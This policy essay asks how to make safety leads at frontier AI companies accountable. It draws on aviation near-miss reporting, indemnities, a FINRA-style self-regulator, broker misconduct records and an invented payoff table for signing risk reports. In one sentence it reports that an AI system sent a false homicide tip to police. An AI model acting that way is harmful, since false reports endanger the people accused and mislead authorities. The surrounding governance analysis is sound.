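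The FAA may still hear about the mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller, and open a case. It then waives the penalty if the pilot meets the conditions listed in NASA guidance and in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*. The violation must have been accidental, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not have shown that she is unqualified. The FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years, and she must have sent her report to NASA within 10 days. Reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

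Pilots seem to trust the scheme. NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, quoted the scheme's director, Linda Connell, as saying that it had received a million reports in 36 years without ever violating a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. She was not a neutral judge, but by then pilots and others were filing more than 60,000 reports a year. Some of them presumably file mainly to get the waiver, but their information is just as useful.

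A similar scheme for AI would suit people who look for problems. A safety lead who discovered that her team had skipped a test could report it, and other companies could check whether they had done the same. Internal channels are a weaker substitute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI's policy on raising concerns did not guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation, though California law now requires large developers to offer both.

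The public may reasonably suspect that the purpose of a confidential reporting scheme is to bury scandals. It is also harder to keep reports anonymous when they come from a handful of companies rather than thousands of pilots. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, suggests replacing written accounts with standard categories, each broad enough to cover many reports. Readers would learn less, and if there were few reports, the categories might have to be so broad that readers would learn almost nothing.

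Confidential reporting can coexist with compulsory reporting. European aviation law has both, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes as proof that regulators can require reports without punishing the people who make them. Under similar rules, an AI company would have to disclose serious incidents publicly in its own name, while its staff could report near-misses in confidence. The American government already leans towards compulsory reporting of security incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional".

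### Indemnity and fitness tests

An indemnity is a promise that somebody else will pay a person's legal costs and damages. It would reduce what a safety lead stands to lose from an honest mistake. The evidence that indemnities attract people is indirect. For example, some security chiefs said in a survey that they wouldn't work without insurance.

People may take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes, so the indemnity should have conditions, as the pilots' waiver does. A safety lead might count as acting in good faith if she believed what she wrote, had seen the test results, and passed on every serious warning she received. Her written warnings would then help protect her, whereas in the SolarWinds case such warnings became evidence. The indemnity should also continue if she is dismissed, or the company could threaten to withdraw it when she disagrees.

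Testing candidates' fitness before appointment would mainly deter people with something bad in their past. Britain's test for bankers seems to have deterred few others. But a test can favour insiders, because examiners may prefer conventional careers and founders who already run their companies never face an appointment. A good test would therefore cover past honesty and competence but not opinions about AI, and would be repeated every year for people already in the job. Founders with enough shareholder votes might ignore a bad result unless the regulator could enforce it.

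### A FINRA for AI

The brokerage industry funds the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

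Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered an independent regulator with industry input. A draft executive order did not win enough support. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the idea.

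Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to set up a standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce any of this.

The obvious worry about an industry-funded self-regulator is that the companies it oversees will capture it. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the way banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis. Public members hold a majority on FINRA's board, but they can develop conflicts of interest too. The article proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment while using only outside money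 to fund the people who define "safe". Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but argues that they can't replace public oversight. That seems right for a body whose founders have not yet said what happens to a company that fails its tests.

Others worry that the body will protect its founders from competition. 李 reports fears that it could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers, who might have little say in the standards. Hassabis's plan would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers a place on the board. The plan would help most small companies, but not one about to catch up with Google.

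Most of these plans concern models, not people. Hassabis lists "vetting key personnel" among the practices companies should adopt, but doesn't say who would do the vetting or what would disqualify someone. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology comes closer to addressing individual responsibility. She says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testing must come with a duty to fix problems and a "clear allocation of responsibilities".

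### What happens to brokers with bad records

FINRA keeps extensive records on individual brokers, which anyone can look up for free in its BrokerCheck database. FINRA's *About BrokerCheck* explains that an entry covers the broker's exams, the past ten years of employment, customer disputes, disciplinary events and some criminal and financial matters. It can include unproven allegations, and the broker may add a comment. The entry stays up for ten years after a broker leaves the industry, and longer for those with certain convictions or penalties. FINRA can also bar people from the industry. Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, finds that FINRA has prioritised this penalty for overt dishonesty and harm to investors.

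Even this much publicity may not drive out dishonest people. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) examined the records of about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Employers did react to misconduct disclosures. In the following year, 48% of the advisers involved left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% of leavers with clean records. Overall, 27% of advisers with new misconduct left the industry, compared with 9% of the rest. Those who found new jobs took a 10% pay cut and tended to join firms that employed more people with bad records and were less likely to fire advisers for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues suggest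 that these firms survive because some customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them.

A public record can therefore change which employers people work for without removing the worst people from the industry. There are far fewer frontier AI companies than brokerage firms, but a safety lead who approves everything would need only one tolerant company to hire her, and her public record would help that company find her. Its models might harm people who were never its customers, so they couldn't have protected themselves by checking her record.

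A record of this kind could also hurt candid people. Egan and colleagues count being fired for cause as misconduct. An AI version of BrokerCheck might have listed the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October and included their denials as comments.

Brokers also get bad records deleted. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 requests for deletion between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations made by customers and firms. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they judged on the merits. Brokers who obtained a deletion were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Because arbitrators were assigned at random, Honigsberg and Jacob could also compare similar brokers who drew lenient and strict ones. Those who got their deletion were more likely to reoffend than those who didn't. An AI register would need some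 way to correct false accusations, and the brokers' experience suggests that people with real offences would use it too.

Naming firms had a clearer benefit. The 2016 study listed the 20 firms with the highest misconduct rates, leaving out the next 20 for lack of space. In the American Economic Association's *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024), Egan explains that the share of advisers with misconduct records later fell from about 12.3% to 11% at the listed firms but hardly changed at the next 20. One listed firm told reporters that it was getting rid of repeat offenders. A company-level disclosure that named no adviser therefore affected who worked at the listed firms. Some of the advisers may have moved to other firms, though apparently few went to the next 20.

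### Should a safety lead sign?

Suppose a company offers two people the job of safety lead, which includes signing the public risk report for each new model. No American state currently requires this signature. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

The careful candidate would get 2 in pay, values the work at 1 and has an outside option worth 1.5. The careless candidate would get the same pay, values the work at 0.5 and has an outside option worth 1. Without a signature, the job leaves each of them 1.5 better off.

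Signing costs the careful candidate 1 in legal risk, because she writes down more warnings that a lawyer could quote, and 0.7 in public hostility. It costs the careless candidate 0.5 and 0.4, plus an expected loss of 0.2 in case someone discovers that he signed without checking. The company can change the terms in three ways:

- It can file the signed copy with a regulator and publish the report under its own name, which cuts the cost of hostility to 0.2 for her and 0.1 for him.
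- It can indemnify honest mistakes, which cuts the legal risk to 0.2 for her and 0.1 for him, since his carelessness usually goes unnoticed.
- It can have an outside auditor compare each report with the test records, which costs her 0.1 in time but raises his expected loss to 1.2.

| Terms | Careful candidate's gain | Careless candidate's gain | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both |
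| Signed public report | -0.2 | 0.4 | Careless only |
| Signed copy to regulator only | 0.3 | 0.7 | Both |
| Signed public report, with indemnity | 0.6 | 0.8 | Both |
| Signed public report, with auditor | -0.3 | -0.6 | Neither |
| Signed public report, with indemnity and auditor | 0.5 | -0.2 | Careful only |

Combining the auditor and the indemnity leaves only the careful candidate, whereas the auditor alone leaves the post empty and the indemnity alone leaves the choice to the company. This result depends on the numbers. If the harm to her from public hostility were 1.3 instead of 0.7, she would turn down even the offer with both, and the company would also have to keep her name off the public version.

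The person who signs a model's test report should certify only that the listed tests took place and that the report includes every result that worried her team, because nobody can honestly certify that a new model is safe. The chief executive should sign separately for the decision to release, so that nobody can later present the statement about the tests as approval of the launch.

Before accepting the job, a candidate should find out what happens if she refuses to sign a disclosure. If the company can quietly replace her with someone more willing, requiring a signature protects nobody. A better rule would make the company leave the signature line blank and send her reasons to the regulator. Her contract could let her shares keep vesting for a year after a refusal, since refusing to sign even one disclosure might otherwise cost her several million dollars.
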